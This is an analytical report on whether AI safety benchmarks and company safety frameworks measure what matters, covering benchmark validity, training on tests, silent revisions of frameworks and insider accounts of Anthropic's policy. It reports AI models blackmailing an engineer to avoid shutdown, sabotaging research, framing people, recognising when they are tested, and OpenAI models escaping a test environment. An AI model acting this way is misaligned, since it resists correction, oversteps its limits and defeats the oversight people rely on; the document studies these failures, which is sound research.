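Psychologists say a test has *construct validity* if its score is good evidence about the thing it names, such as intelligence or harmlessness. *Measuring what Matters* (Bean, Kearns and colleagues, 2025), a review led from Oxford, examined the construct validity of benchmarks across the field. The team started with 46,114 papers from leading conferences and used keywords to cut these to 2,189. A language model screened out most of those, and 29 experts checked the remaining 522 by hand and kept 445. The experts then answered a set list of questions about each benchmark.

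Most of the papers (78.2 percent) defined what they meant to measure, but 47.8 percent of those definitions were contested. Alignment benchmarks often had this problem, since people disagree about what "harmlessness" is. Only 53.4 percent of the papers offered any evidence that the benchmark was valid, and 16.0 percent used statistical tests or estimates of uncertainty when comparing models. Without such tests or estimates, a reader can't tell whether a two-point improvement is due to chance.

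Fewer than a tenth of the benchmarks used complete real-world tasks, and many borrowed questions from exams or older benchmarks, which can distort results in ways that are easy to miss. For example, a mathematics exam taken without calculators uses numbers that are easy to work with, so a model's score on it won't predict how well the model handles large numbers.

The review covers benchmarks of every kind, and only 8.1 percent of them concern alignment. It may also miss tests that companies publish without peer review, which are often the ones in their safety reports. When two reviewers read the same paper, they agreed only moderately. A benchmark published without an argument for its validity may also still be valid. But the review does show that a regulator who picks a published benchmark has roughly even odds of finding any argument that it measures what its name suggests.

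### Training on the test

Correlations can't show what happens when a developer tries to raise a particular safety score, but Anthropic has run something close to an experiment on this. In 2025 its researchers reported that models from several companies, when placed in fictional dilemmas, sometimes did things like blackmail an engineer to avoid being shut down. *Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) describes how the company tried to fix this.

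The researchers first wrote thousands of scenarios resembling the test and trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 responses in which the AI behaved well. Its average rate of misbehaviour across blackmail, sabotage of research and framing someone for a crime fell only from 22 to 15 percent. Training on responses that also reasoned about the ethics of the situation lowered the rate to about 3 percent, and nearly tripling the training data lowered it to about 1 percent.

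The training nearly eliminated the problem on the test but did not reduce misbehaviour on separate automated audits, which cover a wider range of situations. Kutasov and colleagues call this kind of training risky because it makes misalignment harder to detect without removing much of it.

The researchers then tried quite different data, conversations in which a human user faces the ethical dilemma and the AI gives advice. This data matched the best result on the original test with 3 million tokens (fragments of text) instead of 85 million, and the model also did better on the audit. The quality of the advice mattered a great deal. When the researchers skipped the step in which Claude rewrote each answer to fit its constitution, Anthropic's statement of how Claude should behave, the rate rose to 19 percent. In another experiment, training on documents about the constitution and stories of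 well-behaved AIs cut blackmail from 65 to 19 percent, although the stories weren't about blackmail.

This is the best evidence in the field that a safety score can improve while safety in general does not, because the researchers changed the training and then checked the result with a different test. But it comes from one company's study of its own older models, and the audits are imperfect tests. The researchers also used the original test to choose among many versions of the advice data, so they were still optimizing for it, though less directly. A second measure that they had not trained on helped protect against this.

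Anthropic used the test-like scenarios to train two released models, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Haiku 4.5. Sonnet 4.5's blackmail rate was near zero, but in situations far from its training it misbehaved much more often than the later Opus 4.5. Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5 also differ in other ways, so this comparison is weaker evidence than the experiments. *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026* (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, 2026) adds to the known failures of leading models, including sabotaging code and assisting fraud. A developer that had spent the year lowering its models' blackmail rate might not have found any of these.

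### Models that recognise a test

A model may also notice that it is being tested. *Escaping AI's Measurement Trap*, a 2026 essay by Gasser, Mayer-Schönberger and Marco, says there is now direct evidence of this evaluation awareness in leading models, and that these models can also detect what a test is for.

This means scores can mislead in either direction. If a model behaves well because it recognises the test, the score overstates its safety. But Kutasov and colleagues suspect that Claude sometimes took the blackmail scenario for the opening of a dramatic story and acted as AIs in such stories often do. If so, the score understates its safety in ordinary use. Later models may also read about a published test during training, so the researchers experimented on models whose initial training predated the publication of the blackmail study.

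Showing that a model can recognise a test is easier than measuring how much that recognition changed its score. There is no agreed way to correct for this effect, but a developer needs one if its compulsory tests are to mean much. This is therefore one of the areas where compliance work is more likely to encourage open-ended research.

### Does every metric decay?

Gasser and colleagues argue from such findings that AI tests in general are not independent of what they measure, because the same competitive pressures shape both. Developers learn what evaluators look for and models adapt to it, much as Volkswagen's engineers did with emissions tests. A better test helps only until the industry adapts again. They conclude that metrics inevitably decay, and that regulators should expect this and learn from it.

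One part of the argument, that models learn from an evaluation while it is under way with no human needed, goes too far. An ordinary test run doesn't change a model. Someone has to train the model on the results or on similar cases, or choose between versions by their scores. Anthropic, for example, decided to train on scenarios like its test and later stopped. A developer can keep a test out of its training, and an auditor can ask whether it did.

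The claim of inevitability is also hard to test as stated, because it applies to metrics under "sufficient" pressure, and one can always say of a metric that survived that the pressure was too low. The nearest available evidence concerns saturation, the point at which a benchmark no longer separates the best models. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, studied it in 60 language benchmarks. They divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by the expected error to get a ratio, R, and define a saturation index:

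S = exp(−R²)

The index approaches 1 as the gap disappears. On a test of 1,000 questions, the index is about 0.93 if the top model scores 92 percent and the fifth scores 90 percent. If the fifth scores 80 percent, the index is about 0.14.

By this measure, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation. These made up 42.9 percent of benchmarks less than two years old and 54.5 percent of those more than five years old, but the trend with age was not statistically significant. Benchmarks curated by experts were less saturated than others of similar age, and some old ones could still separate the leading models. Keeping the questions secret gave no visible protection against saturation, but this finding is weak because the sample included only four private benchmarks.

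The count of 29 is uncertain, because around four-fifths of the benchmarks moved to a different band when the researchers changed how the formula treats the size of a test. Their order stayed much the same.

*The Benchmark Ceiling* (2026) explains that a test can saturate even if nobody games it, because easy questions stop distinguishing between models as the models improve. Saturation can be good news when it means the models have mastered the task. A test is dangerous when its scores keep improving after they have stopped tracking the hazard, as happened with Anthropic's scenarios. The saturation figures can't be used to estimate how common that is.

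Decay is therefore common enough to plan for, but its speed depends on who wrote the test and what developers do with it. This fits El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorem that the damage from pursuing a measure depends on the pattern of its errors. Gasser and colleagues' practical advice still holds under this weaker conclusion. They want regulators to use several measures that constrain one another, check regularly whether each still tracks the risk, and give every major framework an expiry date. Kutasov and colleagues' second audit shows the value of using several measures. But each added measure is another test to run and document, so a regulator who follows this advice will take up more of the safety team's time, at least at first.

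### When a test that tracks capability is worth passing

A hospital that wants a model that doesn't repeat medical myths has no reason to care whether the model avoids them because of safety training or because it is well informed. Ren and colleagues accept that more capable systems are less likely to cause random accidents. Requiring a minimum score on a test for such myths can improve safety by keeping a weak model out of a job it would do badly.

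The correlation matters more when someone uses the score to judge a developer's safety effort or to decide what researchers should work on. If next year's model will pass anyway, requiring the test takes little research time but also adds little, and a company shouldn't get credit for a safety programme because its model passed. More capable models also bring dangers that these tests don't measure. In Ren and colleagues' data, the models that did best on truthfulness also tended to know the most about biological weapons. A regulator who looked only at the truthfulness score would have thought safety was improving while that danger grew.

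### The missing link to regulation

This evidence shows that tests can mislead, but not that regulation caused anyone to rely on them. Ren and colleagues write that companies safetywash more when they face public pressure or regulatory scrutiny. This is plausible, but their data are model scores, which can't show whether it is true. Their example of misuse is Google DeepMind's habit of reporting the unambiguous half of BBQ as a safety metric, which no law had required. No law had required Anthropic to train two models on scenarios like its blackmail test either. To show that a rule was responsible, one would have to know which tests developers ran before and after it, and what work they dropped to make time for the new ones.

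## What AI developers publish under the new laws

The new laws require the largest AI developers to publish safety frameworks and model reports. Outsiders rarely learn which safety tests a developer dropped or why, but they can read these documents, and researchers have started comparing them across companies and over time. The comparisons help show whether the laws led companies to make new commitments, and whether the new material concerns unsolved problems or items an auditor can easily check.

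### What companies had already promised

AI companies' public documents already described much of what the EU's Code requires before the Code was finished. Stelling, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Mapping Industry Practices to the EU AI Act's GPAI Code of Practice*, searched the public documents of more than a dozen companies for passages that matched the safety measures in the Code's third draft. For most of the measures, they found relevant passages from at least five companies. Such passages are far from proof of compliance, but they suggest that the Code built on existing practice.

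Frameworks have also become easier to write. METR (2025), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, published an example based mainly on the Code, with sample wording and placeholder sections that anyone may reuse. A template saves researchers time, but it also means readers can learn less about a company from a well-formed framework.

Most of the commitments in developers' safety frameworks were weak. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier AI Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray et al., 2025) scored twelve developers' frameworks against 65 criteria adapted from industries such as aviation and nuclear power. On each criterion, a framework got 0 percent if it didn't mention the subject and 100 percent if it was exemplary, and "we may" earned less than "we will". Anthropic scored highest with 34 percent, Cohere scored lowest with 8 percent, and the median was 18 percent. A company that matched the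 highest score any framework got on each criterion would have reached 51 percent overall.

That possible gain is much larger for governance than for risk analysis. Copying the best peers would raise the median company from 20 to 75 percent on governance (committees, reporting lines, audits), but only from 17 to 28 percent on risk analysis. Stelling and colleagues suggest that companies can borrow governance from older industries, whereas risk analysis for AI may need methods still in development. A company under legal pressure to improve its document will therefore probably find it much easier to add a committee than to estimate how likely a disaster is.

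None of the developers scored above 10 percent for having a process to find kinds of risk that nobody had yet identified, which is the commitment closest to open-ended research. For the risk of losing control of a model, most described directions for research instead of specific protections. This counts as a defect in the scoring, and it is one for a regulator, but it may also be the honest answer when nobody has a solution. A company could raise its score by naming a protection that doesn't work, because scores depend on whether a commitment is present, not on how good it is.

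The rankings depend heavily on wording. Meta scored 21 percent and Google DeepMind 20 percent on the 65 criteria, while AI Lab Watch, a watchdog that also counts things like safety research, gave Meta 5 percent and DeepMind 20 percent. SaferAI, the group behind the 65 criteria, had also helped G42 write its framework, which came third. These scores mostly describe the period before California's law took effect, so they are more useful as a baseline than as a measure of the law's effect.

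### How often companies say what they changed

Developers can revise a framework after publishing it. For *Silent Revision*, Zhu (2026) collected the public versions of the same twelve developers' frameworks, along with any explanations the companies published for their revisions. Only seven of the developers had issued more than one labelled version. Zhu compared twelve pairs of consecutive versions from those seven, tracking 710 commitments across them.

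In this study, a commitment is any statement that binds the company to a practice, however loosely. A change to a commitment is material if it alters the scope, the threshold, who must act, how strong the obligation is, what the company will disclose, or what follows from a test result. Zhu then asked whether someone who read only the company's own account would learn of each material change, and sorted the changes into three groups.

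Meta stated in its changelog that it had changed its response to a "high" risk result from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations". This weakening counts as announced. Google DeepMind once defined a danger threshold as AI progress at, for example, twice its 2020–2024 rate. It replaced this with progress "substantially accelerating from historical rates" and announced that it had "sharpened" its definitions. Zhu counts this as partly announced, because the reader learns that the definitions changed but not that this one lost its number. Anthropic dropped a promise to keep a list of further capabilities that might need stronger safeguards. This change was silent because Anthropic did not mention the list in its account of the changes.

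The *silent revision rate* has a strict and a lenient form:

strict rate = (silent + partly announced) / all material changes

lenient rate = silent / all material changes

Companies published accounts of the changes for eight of the twelve pairs. The other four pairs were from xAI, which published none. The eight pairs contained 392 material changes, of which 118 were silent and 134 were partly announced. The strict rate, which counts both groups, is 64 percent, and the lenient rate, which counts only the silent changes, is 30 percent.

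| Revision | Length of the company's account (words) | Material changes | Strict rate | Lenient rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, October 2024 | 4,710 | 79 | 56% | 15% |
| OpenAI, April 2025 | 1,971 | 42 | 57% | 24% |
| Google DeepMind, September 2025 | 863 | 32 | 75% | 41% |
| Microsoft, February 2026 | 291 | 21 | 86% | 62% |
| Anthropic, February 2026 | 14,274 | 86 | 67% | 31% |
| Meta, April 2026 | 1,353 | 81 | 67% | 42% |
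| Google DeepMind, April 2026 | 358 | 27 | 48% | 11% |
| Naver, July 2026 | 2,139 | 24 | 71% | 25% |

Longer explanations did not do much more to identify what had changed. Anthropic's account of its February 2026 revision was by far the longest, but it left two-thirds of the changes unidentified on the strict test. DeepMind's account did best, at 358 words. Accounts that listed more separate items tended to leave a smaller share of changes unidentified, though eight revisions are too few to be sure.

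Zhu also found that 75 percent of the changes to existing commitments weakened, removed or relocated them. On the strict test, 70 percent of weakenings went unidentified, compared with 52 percent of strengthenings.

### How far to trust the figures

The 75 percent figure excludes 173 commitments that companies added, 57 of them by Meta in a single revision. Counting these as material changes too would lower the share of weakenings to about 48 percent. Zhu also coded changes that went in both directions as weakenings, but removing those cases lowers the 75 percent figure only to 70 percent. It is fair to conclude that companies loosened most of the commitments they altered, but not that frameworks are getting weaker overall.

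The gap between weakenings and strengthenings also depends on the test used, and almost disappears on the lenient one, at 33 percent against 30. Companies seldom hid weakenings more completely than strengthenings. More often, they mentioned the subject of a weakening without giving the direction of the change. Zhu thinks the pattern fits the sociological theory of decoupling, in which an organisation shows outsiders a formal structure that differs from what it does. Staff may also write about their new measures because they are proud of them, and Zhu draws no conclusion about motive.

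A Claude model helped with the first round of coding for all 710 commitments. Zhu, who had also written the coding rules and held the hypothesis being tested, reviewed 244 of them individually and later re-examined 249 that repeat runs of the model had disputed. The re-examination and a further review cut the lenient rate from 53 to 30 percent but barely changed the strict rate, which had been 67 percent. Two other Claude models coded a sample of fifty. They agreed closely with Zhu on whether a change was material, but their agreement on whether the company had announced it fell below the usual minimum for even tentative conclusions. No other person coded the documents independently. Anthropic, which makes Claude, is one of the companies studied, though its results are not flattering.

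The strict rate has held up under these checks, so companies probably fail to identify around half or more of their material changes. The figure is 49 percent when counted by section of the document instead of by commitment. The lenient rate deserves less confidence. Nobody has measured these rates in another regulated industry, so it is hard to say whether AI developers are unusually bad at identifying their changes.

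### Why a duty to explain leaves changes hidden

California's law requires a large developer that materially modifies its framework to publish the new text and a justification within 30 days. The EU's Code requires a changelog describing how and why the framework changed. A company can meet both requirements without listing every change. In February 2026, Anthropic candidly explained that it had changed its policy because it wanted commitments that were "difficult but still achievable in the current environment", but a reader would still have to compare the old and new policies line by line to find all 86 changes.

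Zhu proposes requiring developers to list each material change and its direction. A *redline*, a copy of the document with every edit marked, would satisfy this. Anthropic has published redlines for five smaller revisions. Zhu checked one and found that it showed all five material changes, including two that the accompanying prose did not identify. A redline doesn't show which edits matter or the direction of each change, but software can produce one in seconds, so it would take less time from research than most proposals for more disclosure.

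An even simpler rule would require companies to keep every old version online, so that anyone could compare it with the new one. Zhu's study shows that AI can do much of this comparison. In March 2025, Meta replaced its framework with a new file under the same version number. The new file no longer covered models that merely matched the most capable ones, and outsiders can see this only because the Internet Archive had saved the original.

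### Two documents instead of one

In December 2025, Anthropic published a Frontier Compliance Framework to meet California's law and other legal requirements. It kept its older Responsible Scaling Policy as a voluntary statement of what it thinks best practice should be. Version 3.0 of the *Responsible Scaling Policy* explains that the company wanted to keep the policy focused on its most central measures instead of expanding it to cover every obligation. OpenAI made a similar split in May 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* meets "baseline legal requirements," and the company's legal department oversees updates to it. The Preparedness Framework remains the foundation of OpenAI's approach, according to the company's announcement (OpenAI, 2026).

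There is a good case for this arrangement, which resembles Holmstrom and Milgrom's advice to put easily measured tasks and other tasks into separate jobs. Lawyers can maintain the legal document while researchers revise the main policy as they learn more. The changelog of Anthropic's compliance framework, which Zhu reproduces, offers some support. In July 2026, the company revised a threshold for automated AI research in the framework to match a change it had already made in the researchers' voluntary policy.

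Anthropic has named its compliance framework as the document required by California's law, so breaking a promise in it can bring a fine. Breaking a promise that appears only in the company's voluntary policy probably can't, unless the company also misleads the public about it. This gives companies a reason to put their boldest commitments in voluntary policies and to make the binding ones easy to keep.

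One of Zhu's examples is Anthropic's voluntary policy, which until February 2026 described plans for security audits in some detail, including independent checks of the company's threat models, sampling of its controls, and attacks by well-known outside experts. The nearest surviving passage is in the compliance framework, where Anthropic says that it regularly tests its security controls and has them independently reviewed. Anthropic didn't connect the two passages in its account of the revision. When it published the first version of the compliance framework, Anthropic argued that the law would ensure that developers' commitments "can't be abandoned quietly later". It has since withdrawn the first three versions from the site that hosts the framework, so readers can't check the company's description of what it changed.

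Anthropic's voluntary policy has become less firm. The blogger thezvi, in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, calls the new version "a plan of action, not a set of commitments". Anthropic's reasons for the rewrite went well beyond the new laws, so the separation of the voluntary policy from the legal one doesn't fully explain the change. But the separation does allow a company to loosen its main safety policy while fully complying with its legal one.

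Which view is right depends on which document a developer's staff consult when they decide whether to release a model. If they use the voluntary policy and take it seriously, the legal document adds a modest amount of work and protects their research from interference by lawyers. If they use neither, the developer now publishes two documents for show instead of one.

### What the laws added and removed

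The clearest addition is harmful manipulation, such as using a model to run influence campaigns. Stelling and colleagues found that only Google DeepMind's framework covered both manipulation and the three more common risks: cyberattacks, weapons of mass destruction and loss of control. The EU's Code lists all four. Anthropic added what it called "nascent" tiers for manipulation to its compliance framework in March 2026, and OpenAI included manipulation in its legal document two months later.

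OpenAI describes its approach as "exploratory", gives no tiers, and argues that monitoring a model after release may work better than testing it before. The public now knows from this entry that one of the largest developers has no settled way to assess a risk that European rules require it to assess. OpenAI might respond by hiring people to work on the problem, which would be crowding in, or the entry might stay unchanged for years. A later version of the document should give some indication of which.

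Elsewhere, legal language seems to have lowered standards or made them vaguer. Microsoft used to promise a discussion every six months about improving its framework. In February 2026 it changed this to at least every twelve months, giving the reason in its changelog as "Adjusting the update cadence to align with regulatory obligations". The EU's Code requires an assessment every twelve months, so the legal minimum appears to have replaced a stricter voluntary commitment.

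xAI's December 2025 framework said that the company would deploy a model only if it was dishonest less than half the time on MASK, a test of honesty. In June 2026, xAI replaced this with a promise to apply "systemic risk acceptance criteria" with a margin of security, which is close to the Code's own wording. The old threshold was a very low bar, and a company that aimed only at MASK would have been asking for trouble with Goodhart's law. But an outsider could check it, and nobody can check the new sentence. Zhu found no published account of this revision, although California's duty to justify material changes was by then in force.

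In Zhu's figures, companies failed to identify 60 percent of material changes on the strict test in the three revisions published before California's law took effect, and 67 percent in the five published afterwards. Both groups are small, and only Anthropic and Google DeepMind appear in both, so the comparison can't show that the law made things worse. It also doesn't yet show any improvement.

### Test reports before and after

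Neither Zhu nor Stelling and colleagues include system cards, the reports that developers publish with each new model. The closest long-running measure of these is an annual index that scores companies on 100 questions about what they disclose. Wan, Klyman and colleagues (2025) report in *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* that the average score fell from 58 in 2024 to 40 in 2025. They had rewritten many of the questions and added companies such as DeepSeek and xAI, so the two averages aren't directly comparable. But they also report that some companies stopped disclosing information they had disclosed before.

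Companies that had signed the EU's Code scored slightly higher than the others, mostly because they disclosed more about topics such as their usage policies. Signing was voluntary, so these companies may already have been more open. The index also came out in December 2025, before California's law took effect and only months after the EU's duties began.

Wan and colleagues found that developers published plenty of test results but often too little about their methods for anyone to repeat the tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with its tests, and such overlap can easily inflate a score. Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* notes that developers rarely publish leading models' results on responsible AI benchmarks.

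The EU's Code requires developers to send the AI Office a report with details of method and sample outputs, but they need not publish it in full. OpenAI describes its public legal framework as a summary of the one it maintains for Europe. The law may therefore have already improved the information officials receive, without any change that the public could see or an index could measure.

Comparing system cards from 2025 and 2026 could also overstate the laws' effect. In February 2026, six weeks after California's law took effect, Anthropic published a report on the risk that its model Claude Opus 4.6 might sabotage its developers' work. This report is much closer to open-ended research than anything in the compliance framework. Anthropic wrote it to meet a voluntary commitment made at the launch of its previous model, after finding that ruling out a danger threshold required judgements "more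 subjective than we would like". New models also bring new dangers, and a company may report more about them regardless of the law. Isolating the effect of the rules would require comparing similar models from companies that are covered and companies that aren't, and there are very few companies in either group.

### Holding a company to its words

Published commitments have been most useful to people trying to catch a company breaking them. People were doing this before the laws applied. Drew reported in *XAI Broke Its Safety Policy With Coding Model* that xAI had violated a safety policy it published in August 2025 by releasing a model.

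Since January 2026, such a complaint can lead to a fine. *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* (Nolan, 2026) describes the first prominent case. OpenAI had rated its model GPT-5.3-Codex as a "high" cybersecurity risk. The Midas Project, a campaign group, alleged that this rating required safeguards against the model deceiving people or sabotaging research, and that OpenAI had released the model without them. OpenAI replied that the safeguards applied only if the model could also work independently for long periods, that this model couldn't, and that its framework's wording was "ambiguous".

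OpenAI also said it had no definitive way to measure that kind of independence and relied on substitute tests while it developed better ones. Whether the company kept its promise therefore depends partly on an unsolved research problem, which gives it an incentive to work on that problem. But fixing the wording is much easier, and OpenAI had already tried to clarify it in the model's safety report. By the end of May, OpenAI also had a separate legal framework, which replaced the disputed document as the one it offered for compliance with California's law. OpenAI has not said that the dispute led to the change.

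A similar argument followed in July, after OpenAI's models broke out of a test environment. Fortune's *AI safety experts say OpenAI's rogue models may mean the company has* (2026) quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode AI, who thought an internal model appeared to meet OpenAI's published definition of a "critical" cyber capability. Calvin could raise this possibility because OpenAI had published its thresholds years before any law required it, but he could not confirm it without access to the model.

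The Midas Project's *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments* claims that companies tend not to keep their commitments when these conflict with a release. The group looks for violations, so its cases can't show how often companies quietly keep a commitment to their own disadvantage.

### What no document records

None of these studies measures how many hours staff spent on the documents. A published framework doesn't show whether a lawyer drafted it in a week or ten researchers spent months on it, or what they would have worked on otherwise. OpenAI's short entry on manipulation could have followed months of failed experiments or taken an afternoon to write.

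Readers also can't tell from the documents whether anyone is safer. Stelling and colleagues acknowledge that a company's documents may understate or overstate what it does. xAI, for example, committed to sharing its test results but then released its model Grok 4 without a model card. A regulator could learn more by asking companies for the staff numbers and computing budgets for each kind of safety work, before and after a rule took effect. Companies have those figures, but neither California's law nor the EU's Code requires them to publish any.

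## What AI company insiders report, and where staff and money have gone

Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewriting of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, described in February 2026 how the policy had affected the staff's work. The policy was voluntary, but inside the company it worked much like a regulation. It listed dangerous capabilities and the safeguards Anthropic would need before a model reached them. If the safeguards weren't ready, Anthropic was to pause, though a later version let it relax the safeguards if a rival went ahead without equivalent ones.

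Karnofsky helped METR develop the idea in 2023 and joined Anthropic full-time in January 2025. He is married to Daniela Amodei, the company's president, and so has a large financial interest in its success. He is well placed to know what happened, but he was defending a change that he had wanted for a year and that made things easier for the company.

### Work the policy got done

Karnofsky's best example of success is Anthropic's defence against jailbreaks that would get its models to help with chemical and biological weapons. Researchers built classifiers, which are separate filters that read requests and answers and block dangerous ones. He thinks they prioritised this work largely because the policy required strong defences, and that the defences would be weaker without something like it.

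Once the filters were invented, engineers had to fit them into the live product and keep them fast and cheap to run. Other staff had to deal with customers whose harmless requests the filters blocked, decide who deserved an exemption, and make sure partners selling access to the models ran the same filters. Many of these people had other priorities, but by Karnofsky's account, they cooperated because everyone knew the company's leaders had publicly committed to the goal.

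Anthropic gives the policy the same credit in its official assessment. Neither account can show what the company would have built without the policy, but Karnofsky describes a plausible way a rule produced safety work. He isn't sure, though, that this goal deserved all the effort it got.

The report Anthropic wrote when it switched on the stronger safeguards in May 2025 also turned out to be useful. It explained why the company believed the safeguards met its standard. Karnofsky, who worked on it, found that gathering facts from around the company showed where the defences were weakest. Later, when colleagues wanted to loosen a filter, someone would often point out that they would have to explain the change in the next update.

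### Work it may have pushed aside

Karnofsky is less sure about security. The policy focused effort on preventing theft of model weights, the numbers that make up a trained model. In particular, staff worked on limiting how quickly data can leave the company's systems, which makes very large files hard to steal. He considers this a reasonable bet but worries that it drew attention away from many small, dull fixes that would have protected against a wider range of attacks.

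Staff also disagreed about what the standard required. Some thought it meant stopping a skilled employee with authorised access from stealing the weights, which Karnofsky considers unrealistic in the time available. Others assumed a lower standard, which the company could probably have met without the new controls. In this case, one kind of security work may have displaced another with no auditor or government involved.

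He also warns that the people who care most about safety often end up doing the work that a safety policy creates, which risks diverting them from their own top priorities. If they find a requirement unreasonable, they may satisfy its wording and ignore its purpose. Critics worry that regulation will have the same effect on a larger scale. But Karnofsky describes the diversion as a risk and gives no figures for hours or staff, so his account supports the mechanism without showing how large the effect was.

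Karnofsky says the policy's next thresholds seemed to require protection against government-backed attackers. Anthropic's leaders thought models might well reach those thresholds within two years, and he saw no way to build such protection in that time without something like a long pause. The urgency of the earlier work disappeared. Staff could try projects that would probably fail, or improve security gradually and hope the requirement wouldn't apply soon.

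Declaring that a model had crossed one of these lines could have badly damaged the company, and Karnofsky thought it would do the public little good. He felt enormous pressure to find that the models had not crossed them or that the safeguards were on track. He doesn't think the pressure led Anthropic to make any unreasonable decisions, but he is not a neutral judge of that.

The evidence was uncertain enough for such pressure to have an effect. Anthropic's models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so the company could no longer argue convincingly that the risk was low, but the tests couldn't show that it was high either. Anthropic supported a long laboratory trial to find out more, but the results were ambiguous, and more powerful models were available by the time such studies finished.

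A law might produce less of this pressure because it can stop every developer, whereas Anthropic's threshold would have stopped only Anthropic. But Anthropic could rewrite its own policy when it judged that a requirement was doing harm, and even that took about a year. Only legislators can change a statute, and they may take much longer.

### Ambitious, achievable and worth doing

Karnofsky concludes that a safety target works best when it is ambitious but achievable, as the jailbreak goal was. The security goal was too easy on one reading and too hard on the other, and the later thresholds were far out of reach. A target must also be clearly beneficial, which is harder to judge in advance. For example, protecting a model's weights is good, but it may not be the best use of a security team's time.

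Anthropic's old policy set out the safeguards needed to make the risk low, with little regard for whether anyone could build them. Version 3 moves many of those safeguards into a list of industry-wide recommendations, which Anthropic says it can't commit to following alone. The company's own plans now go into a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals, most with dates. Anthropic grades its own progress and says the goals are not hard commitments.

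Every three to six months, the company also publishes a Risk Report describing what its models can do, how they might cause harm, what safeguards are in place and how much risk remains. The reports cover some models that the company uses only internally. Karnofsky expects people to write the reports more honestly because an alarming conclusion no longer triggers a pause.

### The freedom to do nothing

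Karnofsky concedes that the flexibility to do the right thing also lets a company do nothing, and that the policy's text doesn't force anyone to write a good Roadmap or Risk Report. He relies on committed employees and on outsiders who will compare different companies' reports.

Critics think this leaves too little. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes as thezvi, thinks Anthropic now promises only to make a good argument before a release and decides for itself what counts as one. Other critics say that employees had repeatedly described the old policy as binding, and that people had made career decisions because of it. Some of them also dispute that the pressure on judgement that Karnofsky describes is a reason to drop the pause. Under Version 3, a finding that once would have stopped a release may now only add a few pages to a report, so the policy relieves the pressure mainly by making the judgement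 matter less.

In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, published by the research organisation GovAI, Williams and Freund assess the company's policy. They were fairly negative about it at first but became more positive. They think an honest policy is better than a promise the company wouldn't have kept, and they value the new reports. But they point out that Anthropic still sets its own goals, judges its own progress and chooses what to redact. The policy requires outside review of a Risk Report only when the model is extremely capable and the company has redacted a lot. They also fear that other developers will copy the weaker commitments and leave out the reports.

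One of their suggestions is that Anthropic could have committed to minimum staffing or investment for its Roadmap goals. A company that had promised to keep forty people on alignment, for example, would have to explain moving ten of them to documentation.

The argument was still going in October 2026. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) recounts an exchange between Nathan Calvin of Encode AI and Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive. Calvin objected to the new policy and to Anthropic's legal compliance framework, which he said was weaker and had no binding provisions on the use of models inside the company. Amodei defended both as necessary for flexibility. He also listed safety measures that had cost the company money, including its strict biological filters, and said Anthropic had blocked possible attempts to use its models for bioweapons. If so, the work the old policy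 pushed forward has already been of some use.

### The Roadmap's first eight months

Anthropic has kept a public record of its Roadmap goals since February 2026, which allows a partial test of Karnofsky's theory. The goals below come from Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026).

| Goal set in February 2026 | First target date | Outcome by 19 October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Launch long-shot security projects | 1 April 2026 | Launched on time; prototypes followed by the end of September |
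| Study how keeping more customer data could improve safeguards | 1 April 2026 | Finished in March; no new Roadmap goal followed |
| Find jailbreaks better than outside bounty hunters do | 1 January 2027 | Finished early |
| Check Claude's training and behaviour against its constitution | 1 October 2026 | Largely done, then retired |

In May, Anthropic delayed part of the long-shot work by four and a half months and moved the resources to general security improvements, which it thought would do more good. This was the kind of correction Karnofsky had wanted. The company still finished the prototypes by the new date, but it set aside most of the physical security work. A developer held to the same deadline by statute might have had to finish the less useful project first.

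Under the constitution goal, which came closest to open-ended research, Anthropic had said it would thoroughly challenge its own arguments that its models were safe, probably by testing its methods on models deliberately trained to misbehave. It did some of this and published the results, but Anthropic (2026) admits it did less than it had intended. It retired the goal in October while it considered which goals would be most effective for alignment. The Roadmap now has dated goals for security, safeguards, internal monitoring and policy, but none for alignment.

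The retired goal consisted largely of procedures, and one of them had proved useless. Anthropic had checked a sample of its training data for conflicts with the constitution, found nothing that its existing reviews had missed, and stopped running the check routinely. If a law had required the check, Anthropic would still have to run it. A critic could nevertheless see displacement in the list, because the hardest subject was dropped while more manageable ones kept their deadlines. But the list doesn't show what the alignment researchers are doing, and they may be working harder than ever on problems that nobody can sensibly set a deadline for.

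### Counting processors and people

Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) proposes that developers tell the public how they allocate their computing power, among other things. Anthropic estimated that about 6 percent of the computing power it spent on AI research and development between 13 and 20 July 2026 went to safety work, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026).

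This is a useful baseline, but it covers a single week at one company. It is also a poor guide to how people spend their time, because a theorist may need hardly any computing power while an automated test that runs on every new version of a model may need a great deal. A single total for safety work also can't show displacement, since it might not change if a developer doubled its required testing and halved its research. Anthropic plans to place outside evaluators inside the company to monitor measures like these, which would at least make the classification harder to manipulate.

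Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI's safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*, reported in August that OpenAI had paused some training of its leading models and introduced new monitoring, with a compute overhead that the company put at about 20%. This figure is not comparable to Anthropic's 6%, which is a share of research spending rather than an added overhead. OpenAI may have been responding to its models' escape in July or to the European Commission's new power to impose fines. The escape seems the likelier explanation, since the date for the fining power had been known for years.

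People disagree about whether outside evaluators take staff away from research. In the debate that followed Karnofsky's account, someone involved in hiring at METR said that only two or three of its current employees had previously held full-time jobs in technical AI safety. A critic replied that about half the people on the staff list had been around the field for four to eight years and would probably be working on another safety project if METR didn't exist. Both could be right, because an organisation can hire almost nobody away from a research job and still recruit people who would otherwise have taken one.

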